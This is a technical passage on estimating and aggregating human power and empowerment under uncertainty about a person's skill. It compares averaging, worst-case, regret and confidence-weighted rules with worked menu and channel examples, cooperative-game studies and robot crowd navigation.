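The same comparison shows that weighting models only by how well they predict a person's next action can favour the wrong model. The network trained on all the sessions predicted next actions best of the eight models, with a cross-entropy of 1.89 on solo play (lower is better). A model that combined this network with planning ahead scored slightly worse, at 1.98, but completed 75% of the house in ten minutes, close to the human figure. A power estimate needs the modelled person to reach goals about as often as the real one does,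 and the network on its own was far from the human rate.

Generating more models from the same source doesn't help either, because even thousands of them may include no behavior that the source lacked. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), a network learned from recordings of an existing population to produce new simulated partners for Overcooked. That population had never learned to cook with tomatoes, and the network didn't produce partners who used them. Assistants trained with the new partners did better than those trained with the original population, but both coped poorly with real people.

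A separate test set may share the fault. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a population of 16 partners with various styles and skill levels, and a second population of 16 for testing, generated by the same procedure. This test can show that an assistant copes with unfamiliar partners of that kind, but it can't reveal what the procedure leaves out. Models in an ensemble are more likely to make different mistakes if they come from different sources, such as imitation, limited planning and measured human reaction times.

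### Four averages and four menus

"Take the average" is not yet a rule, because the system can average at several points in the calculation. The three people with skill weights of 4, 16 and 64 make the differences visible. With equal weights and ζ = 2, the system could:

- average β, and find the best menu for the one imaginary person who has that β;
- compute each person's power in bits, and choose the menu with the highest average;
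- average the three people's chances of reaching each goal, and compute power from that average chance;
- average the effective number of options, 2^I, which is the number of certain outcomes that would give the person the same power.

The table gives the menu that each rule selects, along with each person's regret, the power they lose compared with their own best menu.

| What the system averages | Menu | Regret at w = 4 | Regret at w = 16 | Regret at w = 64 |
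|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 15 options | 0.85 bits | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Power in bits | 14 options | 0.78 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Each goal's chance | 32 options | 1.67 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Effective number of options | 50 options | 2.23 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.02 bits |

Averaging β is the simplest rule and does well here, but partly by luck. β and w are two ways of writing the same skill, yet averaging w instead gives a menu of 27 options. A rule is hard to defend when its answer depends on the designer's choice of notation. This rule also ignores the spread of the ensemble, so it would give the same menu if all three people had w = 16.

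Averaging chances and averaging effective numbers both favour skilled people, because both add up quantities that are larger for them. With 50 options, the effective number is 0.3 for the least skilled person, 3.0 for the middle one and 16.0 for the most skilled. The most skilled person supplies 83% of the total, so averaging effective numbers leads to a menu close to the one that suits them.

The effect is milder with chances. When the menu grows from 14 options to 32, the least skilled person's chance of picking correctly drops from 24% to 11%, and the most skilled person's drops from 83% to 67%. The most skilled person loses more percentage points, so their loss lowers the average chance more. But the least skilled person's chance has roughly halved, which lowers their power by about 2 bits before counting the extra goals. An average in bits reflects this because halving anyone's chance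 subtracts the same number of bits.

The averaging rule also determines how much the weights matter. If the designer doubles the weight of the least skilled person relative to each of the others, averaging in bits shortens the menu from 14 options to 9, while averaging effective numbers shortens it only from 50 to 48. A designer who averages effective numbers could therefore believe that careful weights protect beginners when the weights barely change the menu.

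The reported power also depends on when the averaging is done, even if the menu stays the same. For a menu of 32 options, averaging the bits gives 1.50 bits, averaging the chances first gives 2.18, and averaging the effective numbers first gives 2.64. A company that wanted to show that its product empowered people could raise the reported figure by more than one bit by averaging at a different step.

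Heitzig and Potham have another rule, which they use for combining the power of several people. It is averse to inequality:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over the people

The parameter ξ is positive, and higher values give more protection to whoever has least power. If the three people share one menu and ξ = 1, this rule selects a menu of 6 options. The regrets are then 0.17 bits for the least skilled person, 0.29 for the middle one and 1.65 for the most skilled, roughly the reverse of the pattern with the 32-option menu. Heitzig and Potham use a similar formula for uncertainty about the future, but don't apply it to uncertainty about the capability model.

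Because all the goals are equally attainable in this example, most of these rules average the effective number of options raised to some power q, and differ only in q. Setting q to 1 gives 50 options, 1/2 gives 32, a value close to 0 gives 14, and −1 gives 6. The designer who picks an average therefore chooses how much the result depends on the most and least skilled members of the ensemble.

The right setting depends on what the ensemble represents. If three real people will share the menu, the choice is about fairness between them, and a rule such as Heitzig and Potham's at least makes the trade-off explicit. If one person's skill varies unpredictably, say with fatigue, the average chance is that person's chance of success, and 32 options is correct for ζ = 2. If one person has a stable skill that the system doesn't know, averaging in bits is the natural choice because it minimises the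 expected regret in bits.

For that last person, averaging avoids the worst outcomes but still makes both kinds of mistake. With 14 options, nobody loses more than 0.78 bits, whereas confusing the least skilled person with the most skilled causes a loss of 2.53 bits. But the least skilled person still gets nearly five times their best number of options, and the most skilled gets less than a quarter of theirs. Their losses are nearly equal because this example uses three evenly spaced values of β and sets ζ = 2, which makes clutter and over-restriction equally harmful.

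### Mixing models of a channel

Empowerment raises the same question about the order of operations, but with a different answer. The capacity of a button panel doesn't depend on skill unless the designer treats the person's slips as part of the channel. Suppose that someone intends to press one of two buttons and presses the other with probability ε. The capacity from intention to outcome is then

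1 − h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2 (1 − ε)

If the system has one model with an error rate of 0.1 and another with 0.3, the capacities are 0.531 and 0.119 bits, and their average is 0.325 bits. If the system instead mixes the models first, it gets a single channel with an error rate of 0.2 and a capacity of 0.278 bits.

Mixing first can never give a higher figure than averaging the capacities, because mutual information is convex in the channel: for a fixed pattern of actions, the information carried by a mixture of channels is at most the average of what the separate channels carry. To see why, let M be the true model, which chance selects independently of the action A. Someone who sees the outcome S′ and also learns M can't know less about A than someone who sees S′ alone, so

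I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′, M) = the average over M of I(A; S′ | M)

The equality holds because M alone carries no information about A. The left side is the information carried by the mixed channel, and the right side is the average information carried by the separate channels. The relation holds for any distribution over actions, including the one that achieves the mixed channel's capacity. Since no separate channel can carry more than its own capacity, the mixed channel's capacity can't exceed the average of the separate capacities.

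Averaging two models into one channel can reduce the capacity to zero. If the models have error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, each channel has a capacity of 0.531 bits, because pressing the wrong button nine times in ten is as informative as pressing the right one nine times in ten. But an equal mixture of the two has an error rate of 0.5, and therefore no capacity.

These two figures make different assumptions about what the person knows. The average of the capacities is right if the person knows which channel they have. Someone who knows that the buttons are reversed can aim for the other button and get what they want 90% of the time. The capacity of the mixture is right if chance selects a channel afresh at each press and the person has no clue which one it is. A system that mixes its models because it is uncertain about the person's type treats the person as equally uncertain, and so underestimates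 their control. A new user who has not yet discovered that the buttons are reversed probably starts with a level of control near the mixture's figure and moves towards the average as they learn.

The reversed buttons affect human power differently, because a capability model has to include whether the person knows about them. If they don't, their chance of reaching each goal is 0.1, which gives −5.64 bits, compared with 0.70 bits for the person with an error rate of 0.1. The average is −2.47 bits. Mixing the chances first gives 0.5 for each goal, and therefore −1 bit, so mixing raises the estimate here.

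The same gap appears in the rearranged interfaces that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied. In their example with two goals, swapping the outcomes leaves 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal but cuts the chance of reaching it from 90% to zero.

When capability models differ only in the overall level of skill, as in the menu example, mixing their chances never gives less human power than averaging the models' separate values, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. When the models differ in which goals the person can reach, mixing can give less. Suppose that under one model the person always attains A and never B, and under another the reverse. Each model alone gives 0 bits, but mixing them gives each goal a chance of 1/2, which yields −1 bit at ζ = 2. No single correction for model uncertainty could therefore work for both measures, or even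 for every ensemble under one of them.

### Evidence from assistants trained with varied partners

The best evidence on the value of varied human models comes from cooperative games, where researchers train an assistant with many simulated partners so that it will work well with a stranger. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced an influential method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately to play Overcooked with copies of themselves. They saved each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them partners at three levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these partners.

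Strouse and colleagues also tested which kind of variety was responsible for the results:

| Training partners | Deliveries with an imitation of a human | Deliveries with an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Three skill levels and several network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners with several network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

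Variation in the partners' skill mattered far more than variation in their network design, which added nothing once skill varied. In a study with 114 people, teams that included the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with an imitation of human players. Leaving out the less skilled partners again lowered the score. This is a good reason to vary β in a power estimate before varying how the models are implemented.

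Later work suggests that the accuracy of the human models can matter as much as their variety. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one Minecraft assistant for each of their eight human models, then tested every assistant with every model. Two models, which assumed that people act rationally or with Boltzmann-style noise, produced the worst assistants. These models completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning.

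Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these assistants for a study in which 16 people built the same house alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. The chosen assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to copy a human helper and 4.0 for the expert. The chosen assistant relied on a single human model rather than an ensemble, although that model had a memory and could in principle adjust to the skill of the builder it was imitating. Laidlaw and colleagues used the eight models to choose between assistants, which may be a better use of a doubtful model than averaging it with others.

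In 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners, training an agent across a large range of generated layouts with six partners, each saved at early, middle and late stages. Then 73 people played with it and with five competing agents in two kitchens that were not in its training. It had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. However, one of the competing agents had trained with the most varied partners, by the researchers' own measure. Variety among partners is therefore not enough to predict success with people, though the methods differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

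*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study in which 40 people played Overcooked with an agent trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. The agent coordinated well with people, but scores were generally lower than with AI partners, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience with the game. Even a broad set of simulated partners seems to leave out some of the ways people are inexperienced.

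These results support including low-skill models and testing the set of models against real people, but they don't support any particular averaging rule for power. Overcooked has one goal, soup, and an assistant can raise the score by doing the cooking itself. The person's own ability to bring about various outcomes might stay the same or shrink. The studies also report scores mainly as averages over participants, so a method could rank first by helping experienced players a lot while hindering beginners.

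The trained agents also faced a different choice from the menu designer's. Fictitious Co-Play maximises the average score over its partners, which resembles the averages that favour skilled people. But its agent has a memory, so it can adapt to how a partner plays. Zhang and colleagues saw their agent do this in a kitchen with two pots. With a well-trained partner, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently because the partner was likely to add an onion to the same pot. With a poorly trained one, it tended to take its onion to the other pot, so that at least one soup got started. An agent that can tell its partners apart doesn't have to lower its score with one to raise its score with another, so the choice of average matters much less. The choice matters most for a system that must fix the menu before the person has pressed anything.

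## Planning for the worst case or the largest regret

Averaging requires a weight for every capability model, and designers often have no good basis for choosing the weights. Some rules need only the list of models. They judge each menu by the model under which the person does worst, and their recommendations depend on whether "worst" means having the least power or losing the most.

### Planning for the least skilled person

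The simplest of these rules maximises the worst-case estimate. For each possible menu, the system computes human power under every model and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the menu whose lowest figure is highest:

choose k to maximise the minimum over w of I(k, w)

For the three people with skill weights of 4, 16 and 64, and with ζ = 2, most of this calculation is unnecessary. The chance of picking correctly, w / (w + k − 1), rises with w on every menu of two or more options, so the least skilled person always has the lowest power. The rule therefore picks that person's best menu, which has 3 options, and the most skilled person loses 2.53 bits compared with their own best menu. The designer would get the same menu by assuming w = 4 for everyone, and adding people with higher w to the list would not change it.

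The same thing happens whenever one model gives the least power under every choice open to the system. Planning for the worst case then means using a single skill estimate at the bottom of the range. Only the lowest member of the ensemble affects the result, so using an ensemble only looks like hedging, and a designer may have added that member without much thought. If the list also includes someone with w = 2, the best menu for the worst case shrinks to a single option, which leaves everyone with exactly 0 bits of power. The most skilled person loses 4.02 bits.

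Planning for the worst case can even reduce the protection people get from confirmations. Suppose the candidates press the wrong button 1%, 10% and 30% of the time, with γ = 0.99. The worst case is the 30% person, who does best with three presses, so the rule requires three, which lowers the others' empowerment very little. Now add someone who presses wrongly 49% of the time. This person is the worst off however many presses the system requires, and does best with one because their presses are nearly random. The rule therefore drops all the confirmations. The near-random person gains 0.03 bits compared with two presses, while the 30% person loses 0.61 bits compared with the three presses they had before.

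### Planning for the largest regret

Minimax regret compares each person with what they could have had, and picks the menu whose largest regret is smallest:

choose k to minimise the maximum over w of [ I(best menu for w, w) − I(k, w) ]

For the three people, this gives a menu of 14 options, with a largest regret of 0.78 bits. The most skilled person can now lengthen the menu as strongly as the least skilled person shortens it. With ζ = 2, the menu's length is the geometric mean of the lengths of the shortest and longest best menus, √(3 × 63), or about 13.7, rounded to a whole option.

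Averaging power in bits also gave 14, but only because the three candidates had equal weights and evenly spaced values of β. Minimax regret does not use the weights, so the answer would still be 14 if the designer were almost sure that the person was a beginner. It depends only on the least and most skilled candidates. Adding an expert with w = 256 lengthens the menu from 14 options to 28, while adding a beginner with w = 2 instead shortens it to 8. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to justify including the most skilled candidate as carefully as the least skilled one.

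The rule's choice also depends, awkwardly, on menus that it doesn't choose. Suppose the screen has room for only 20 options. Menus of 14 and 20 options both fit, and everyone's power under each menu that fits is unchanged, yet the rule now picks 11. This happens because the most skilled person can no longer have 63 options, so they have less to regret and less influence on the choice.

Regret also treats a bit as equally valuable to everyone. With 14 options, the least skilled person falls from 0.42 bits to −0.37, while the most skilled falls from 4.02 to 3.27. Someone who thinks a person's last remaining bit of power matters more than their fourth will want a shorter menu.

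### A middle course

Conditional value at risk, a measure that investors use for heavy losses, lies between the worst case and the average. The designer picks a fraction α, and the system averages power over the fraction α of the ensemble in which the person has the least power. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average in bits, and a small enough α gives the worst case. Equivalently, an adversary changes the weights to make the average as low as possible, but may not raise any model's weight to more than 1/α times its original value. This makes α easier to interpret, because 1/α is the largest factor by which the designer thinks any weight could be too low.

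With equal weights and α = 1/2, the least skilled person counts for two thirds of the average and the middle person for one third, so the best menu has 5 options. At α = 2/3, the two people count equally and the best menu has 7 options.

| Rule | Menu | Regret at w = 4 | Regret at w = 16 | Regret at w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 3 options | 0 bits | 0.85 bits | 2.53 bits |
| Average of the worst half | 5 options | 0.09 bits | 0.42 bits | 1.88 bits |
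| Average of the worst two thirds | 7 options | 0.25 bits | 0.20 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Minimax regret | 14 options | 0.78 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.75 bits |

The step from 3 options to 5 is worthwhile because the least skilled person loses 0.09 bits while the most skilled gains 0.65. An unlikely candidate also distorts the result less here than under a strict worst case, because its weight limits its influence. But the rule still favors less skilled people. When the candidates differ only in overall skill, the worst-off part of the ensemble always consists of the least skilled, and the most skilled person has no influence until α exceeds 2/3. A designer who worries equally about clutter and over-restriction could average the largest regrets instead of the lowest levels of power.

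### The level of power and a change in power

The worst-case rule makes a pessimistic assumption about how much power people have. This can lead to the opposite action from a pessimistic assumption about whether a change will hurt them.

Suppose the current menu has 15 options and the system could cut it to 3. The cut raises the worst-case level of power from −0.43 bits to 0.42, so the rule favours it. But the middle person would lose 0.85 bits and the most skilled would lose 1.84. If the real user is either of them, the cut disempowers that user.

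A designer might therefore adopt the opposite rule and allow a change only if no candidate would lose by it. The system then can't change any menu of 3 to 63 options, because shortening it would hurt the most skilled candidate and lengthening it would hurt the least skilled. Whoever set the original menu has in effect decided its length, even if they chose one of the two extremes.

Heitzig and Potham mention the related idea of having a system pursue some other objective provided that human power never falls, but they warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. They have a single capability model in mind. With several models, the designer would also have to specify which estimates of power must not fall. Applying the condition only to the worst-case estimate permits the cut from 15 options to 3, while applying it to every model's estimate separately produces the frozen menu.

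A small tolerance loosens the rule considerably. If the menu has 3 options and the designer lets any candidate lose up to 0.1 bits, the system can expand it to 5. But the designer has to measure the loss from a fixed starting point. Adding one option never takes more than about 0.08 bits from the least skilled person. A system that checked each step separately could therefore go from 3 options to 63 without breaking the limit, even though that person would have lost all 2.53 bits.

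### When planning for the worst case adds clutter

In the menu example, planning for the worst case removes options because the candidates differ only in how skilled they are. But people also differ in what they are good at, and planning for the worst case can then add options.

Suppose someone wants one of two things and can ask for it by touch or by voice. Person A succeeds 90% of the time by touch and 50% by voice. Person B succeeds 50% of the time by touch and 90% by voice. If the system offers both modes, each person sometimes uses the wrong one or mixes them up, and succeeds 80% of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is:

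| What the system offers | Person A | Person B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch only | 0.70 bits | −1.00 bits | −1.00 bits |
| Voice only | −1.00 bits | 0.70 bits | −1.00 bits |
| Both | 0.36 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.36 bits |

The worst-case rule offers both modes. Either person would have done better with only one, so the rule creates option clutter, though many people would expect it to simplify an interface. Neither person is always the worst off, and no single estimate of skill would lead to the same choice.

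Offering both modes adds clutter, but it is still reasonable if the system knows nothing more. Minimizing the largest regret leads to the same choice, with a regret of 0.34 bits for each person, and so does averaging in bits. But that regret measures what the system would gain by finding out which person it is helping, and a single question might be enough. A worst-case rule applied to a fixed list of people gives the system no reason to ask, so it will keep offering both modes unless someone arranges for data to narrow the list.

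### Worst-case empowerment and what the person knows

Applying a worst case to channel capacity raises a question that communication engineers answered long ago. They call a set of possible channels, only one of which is in use, a compound channel. Lapidoth and Narayan (1998), in *Reliable communication under channel uncertainty*, survey this and other models of an unknown channel, each with its own capacity. For a person at a panel, two candidate definitions of worst-case empowerment are:

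- max–min capacity = max over p(a) of the min over channels of I(A; S′)
- minimum of the capacities = min over channels of the max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Under the max–min definition, the person must pick one way of using the buttons that works tolerably on every channel, whereas under the minimum of the capacities, they can fit their presses to the channel they actually have. The max–min figure can therefore never be higher. Shrader and Permuter (2007) explain in *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel* that the max–min figure applies when the sender does not know which channel is in use, and the minimum of the capacities applies when the sender does.

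An extreme version of the touch and voice example shows how much the minimum of the capacities can exceed the max–min capacity. Suppose there are two lamps, two touch commands and two voice commands. For one person, each touch command reliably lights its own lamp, while voice commands light a lamp at random. For the other person, the modes are reversed. Each person's channel has a capacity of 1 bit, reached by using only the mode that works for them, so the minimum of the capacities is 1 bit. Someone who doesn't know which mode works does best in the worst case by splitting their commands evenly between the two. Half of their commands then carry 1 bit each and the rest carry nothing, so the max–min capacity is 0.5 bits.

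Most people know whether they are better with their hands or their voice, even if the system lacks that information. The minimum of the capacities is therefore the right worst case for them, and the max–min figure suits only someone new to the interface.

Newcomers can also learn. Shrader and Permuter prove that if the sender sees what arrives, and each use of the channel is independent of earlier uses, the sender can achieve the minimum of the capacities. With a short list of channels, the sender can simply use some early signals to identify the channel, then switch to the best pattern for it. A person who tries each mode a few times and watches the lamps is doing much the same. The result can fail when the channel has memory. They show that feedback gives no benefit on a compound version of the Gilbert–Elliott channel, which moves between good and bad states over time. A person whose ability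 varies with tiredness may resemble that channel more than a fixed one, so a designer shouldn't assume that practice will always close the gap.

The two definitions give the same value when the candidates differ only in their error rates. With two buttons and error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, pressing both buttons equally often is best on either channel, so both definitions give 0.119 bits. Loyka and Charalambous (2016) studied the conditions under which the two definitions agree, so that the sender gains nothing from knowing the channel.

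A worst case can also give a higher estimate than mixing the models. For the pair of channels with normal and reversed buttons, the mixture has zero capacity, but both worst-case definitions give 0.531 bits. That guarantee doesn't help a user who wants a particular lamp and doesn't know about the reversal.

### A minimum over the AI system's own actions

The equations in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 proposal contain a minimum over the AI system's own actions. This minimum expresses the modelled person's deliberately unrealistic pessimism about what the system will do, though a reader could easily mistake it for a hedge against uncertainty about human skill.

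Heitzig and Potham keep two values for each goal. The first is the person's cautious assessment, which includes the minimum and determines how the modelled person acts. The second is the system's assessment of how often the person will attain the goal, given what the system actually plans to do. Only the second enters the power score, so the pessimism affects the score only by changing what the modelled person does.

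It can still make a skilled person look incompetent. Suppose a flawless user operates the four-lamp panel, where the AI system lights the lamps and has made no commitments. The system could light the wrong lamp after any press, so the modelled person sees no value in any button and presses at random. Even if the system intends to light the correct lamp every time, the person has a 25% chance of reaching each goal and a power of −2 bits, the same as someone with no skill. If the system commits to following the labels, that alone raises the person's power to 2 bits.

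This minimum does not protect against a wrong value of β. Doing so would require a separate set of calculations for each candidate value and a rule for combining the results. The 2026 version of the proposal drops the minimum but still includes a proof that a system generally has an incentive to commit itself if a perfectly rational person thinks any action the system hasn't ruled out is possible.

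### Pessimism at every step

Most tasks take several steps, which can make a worst-case rule more pessimistic than its designer intended. Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes, which specify the probability of each next state for every state and action. The person's behaviour helps determine the next state, so an AI system that is uncertain about the person is also uncertain about these probabilities. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a range, and the system plans for the worst values in it.

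The calculation is strongly NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist (*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). Researchers therefore commonly assume rectangularity, meaning that the uncertainty at each state is independent of the uncertainty at every other state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how a system can then find the best plan efficiently by working backwards from later states to earlier ones, much as it would if it knew the probabilities.

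Choosing the worst case independently at each step can combine the weaknesses of different people into a person who doesn't exist. Suppose a task has one step that requires touch and another that requires voice. Person A succeeds at the touch step with probability 0.9 and the voice step with probability 0.5, and Person B has the reverse probabilities, so each has a 45% chance of completing the task. An independent worst case uses B's probability for touch and A's for voice, which gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With ζ = 2, that understates both people's power by 1.70 bits. The system would then choose a more limited procedure with a 40% chance of success, even though both people would do better with the original task.

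The assumption is harmless when candidates differ only in overall skill, because the least skilled candidate is the worst at every step. It is also reasonable if a person's abilities vary from moment to moment. It causes problems when candidates have different, stable strengths, which is also when an ensemble can improve most on a single estimate.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, address both sources of over-caution. They minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest value, and they limit how often an imagined adversary may switch between models. If the adversary must keep the same model for n steps, a larger n rules out more of the impossible combinations. In the touch and voice task, n = 2 is enough to restore the correct figure of 45%. The computation required grows steeply with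 n.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and the navigation of an underwater glider. The medical problem is the closest to estimating human power, because its models represent patients who respond differently to the same treatments, and it is unknown which patient is being treated. Their method generally had a lower maximum regret than its competitors, including the standard worst-case plan, across 250 randomly generated versions of the medical problem and in the other two domains. One exact method was competitive but too slow for larger problems. Performance improved substantially as n increased, and the advantage mostly held on 100 models that were not used in planning, though the methods' results were closer for the glider.

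The test measured the same quantity that the new method minimises, so it was bound to favour that method somewhat. No one has run a similar comparison for human power. But the results suggest that a designer can lower the largest regret by a useful amount without knowing how likely each model is. They also suggest that keeping each model intact over several steps matters, as does the choice of rule.

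Rigter and colleagues also found that plans with some memory did better, because past events can indicate which model is true. They recommend planning in advance for settings such as medicine, where regulators must inspect the plan before anyone uses it. A similar argument applies to a menu that someone must approve before release.

### The freezing robot

The best-known example of over-caution about people comes from robots that move through crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". When the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

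The obvious explanation is that the predictions are too uncertain. If a robot allows for everywhere each pedestrian might go, these regions soon cover the whole floor. The menu freezes in a similar way, because each candidate rules out some changes and together they rule out all of them. Many engineers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this would not solve the problem. Even a robot that knew exactly where each person was heading could freeze in front of people walking shoulder to shoulder, because it would treat their paths as fixed when real people make room. Trautman built a planner that predicted how the robot and pedestrians would adjust to each other, and collected data from 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. The planner performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely, in crowds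 of nearly one person per square metre. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This may be partly because extreme evasive moves are themselves dangerous. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Similarly, the menu formula does not account for people learning to filter a long menu. Estimating w more carefully would not fix this, because the formula wrongly treats the person's behaviour as independent of what the system offers.

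Over-caution also does harm well before a robot visibly freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the usual definition of freezing covers only the extreme case, and that in thinner crowds robots also move too timidly or push in too fast. It cites a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In another study, the robot did not stop until the density reached 0.55. A designer who checked only for complete stops would miss most of this range, and checking only for empty menus would likewise miss most over-restriction.

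The remedy of assuming cooperation can also fail. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot crossed their paths. They ran the study in the United States and France, with a different robot at each site, and each person worked alongside five versions of the robot's prediction model. The simplest ignored people, and the most elaborate planned a joint path for the robot and the people around it. In these tight spaces, people often did not return the robot's cooperation, and the models that assumed they would did no better than simpler ones. When the robot moved more efficiently, people were often less efficient and less comfortable.

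Stratton and colleagues' results make it hard to treat cooperation as a safe general assumption, though they don't contradict Trautman's, because a dining hall and a cramped workspace call for different behaviour. A model that predicts people will step aside keeps the robot from freezing by making more optimistic predictions, and when those are wrong, part of the burden falls on the people. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) proposes another method for avoiding freezing in mixed crowds that the robot can only partly see.

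People may not object to an over-cautious robot. *Look Further* (2026), which proposes that robots in residential buildings start making room for people from 8 metres away, describes an earlier study in which participants compared several ways for a robot to behave when it met them. They rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour, and passing quickly as the least polite and least trusted. Those ratings came from people the robot was meant to avoid disturbing, and someone waiting for it to deliver a parcel might have judged stopping differently.

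## Weighting the estimate by confidence in the model

A confidence-weighted estimate becomes more cautious when the candidate models disagree more, or when they have predicted the person badly. A worst-case rule with a fixed list of candidates stays just as cautious even after a year of accurate predictions.

### Subtracting the disagreement

A simple way to use disagreement is to subtract it from the average:

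estimate(k) = mean of I(k, w) − λ × standard deviation of I(k, w)

The standard deviation measures how far the candidates typically lie from their mean, and the designer chooses the multiplier λ. For the three people with skill weights of 4, 16 and 64, with equal weights and ζ = 2, the rule selects these menus:

| Multiplier λ | Menu | Regret at w = 4 | Regret at w = 16 | Regret at w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
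| 0 | 14 options | 0.78 bits | 0.00 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 0.5 | 7 options | 0.25 bits | 0.20 bits | 1.47 bits |
| 1 | 4 options | 0.03 bits | 0.59 bits | 2.15 bits |
| 1.5 | 3 options | 0 bits | 0.85 bits | 2.53 bits |
| 2 | 2 options | 0.06 bits | 1.27 bits | 3.07 bits |
| 3 | 1 option | 0.42 bits | 2.09 bits | 4.02 bits |

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary average in bits, and by λ = 1.5 it gives the worst-case menu. Raising λ further makes the menu shorter than even the least skilled person would want. The three people's levels of power are closer together on short menus, and with a single option they are identical, because nobody can pick wrongly. A system with a large λ therefore removes options to bring its models' estimates closer together.

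The penalty can also lower the estimate when a feature is an improvement. Suppose λ = 1.5, the menu has 3 options, and a new feature would give the most skilled person another half a bit without affecting the others. The mean rises, but the spread rises more, so the estimate falls from 0.36 bits to 0.25 and the system would reject the feature even though it harms nobody.

The same λ can also produce different amounts of caution in different ensembles. Among n equally weighted candidates, the lowest is at most √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean. With three candidates, any λ above 1.41 therefore puts the estimate at or below the worst case, while with ten candidates this is guaranteed only when λ is at least 3. A designer who copies λ from another project may get a much more cautious estimate than they intended.

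A lower quantile avoids these problems. The 10th percentile is the level of power that the person exceeds with 90% probability, according to the ensemble. When candidates differ only in overall skill, using it amounts to planning for a person at the 10th percentile of skill, so the designer can at least see which person the system is planning for. If β is equally likely to lie anywhere between the values for w = 4 and w = 64, the 10th percentile gives a menu of 4 options, the 25th gives 7, and the median gives 15.

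But a quantile doesn't reflect how low the values below it are. A candidate with 5% of the weight has no effect on the 10th percentile, however badly the menu suits them. With only three candidates, the estimate also jumps from 3 options to 15 as the chosen percentile passes 33.

The designer could instead blend a learned model of the person with a cautious default:

estimate(k) = c × I(k, learned model) + (1 − c) × I(k, default model)

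Here c is the confidence in the learned model, between 0 and 1. If the learned model has w = 64 and the default has w = 4, the best menu has 52 options at c = 0.9, 14 at c = 0.5 and 5 at c = 0.25. The blend does not correct for a wrong default, so a default of w = 4 gives every skilled newcomer a short menu. The blend also needs a rule for setting c. An obvious rule is to base c on how accurate the model's past predictions were, which roboticists have used for a similar purpose.

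### β as a measure of the robot's confidence

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies how a small flying robot can avoid a person walking through the same room. The robot predicts the person's path with a Boltzmann model, in which steps that lead more directly to a known destination are more probable. When β is high, the forecast stays close to the shortest path, and it spreads over the room as β falls.

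Fisac and colleagues read a low β as a sign that the robot's model is failing, whereas researchers usually read it as a sign that the person is irrational. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, argues that when a person's behaviour doesn't match a model, the main reason is that the model cannot fully capture that behaviour. Someone who walks around spilt coffee is acting sensibly, but looks erratic to a robot that doesn't know about the spill.

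The robot keeps a weight on each of about ten values of β and updates the weights after every step the person takes:

new weight of β ∝ old weight of β × probability of the observed step under β

If a low β gives a sideways step a probability of 10% and a high β gives it 1%, seeing one such step changes their weights from 50% each to 91% and 9%. The robot gradually moves the weights back towards equality, so older evidence counts for less. It forecasts the person's position using every value of β in proportion to its weight, and rejects any planned position where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%. When the person does something unexpected, the forecast widens and the robot gives them more room or takes a longer route.

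Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values, β = 0.05 for low confidence in the robot's model of the person and β = 10 for high confidence. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three robots performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot generally stayed further from them than the other two did, and it finished sooner. When people walked to a destination that was missing from the robot's model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

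These results are good for a method that adjusts a single number, but the comparison leaves out fixed values of β between the two extremes. The people were also recorded, so they could not react to the robot.

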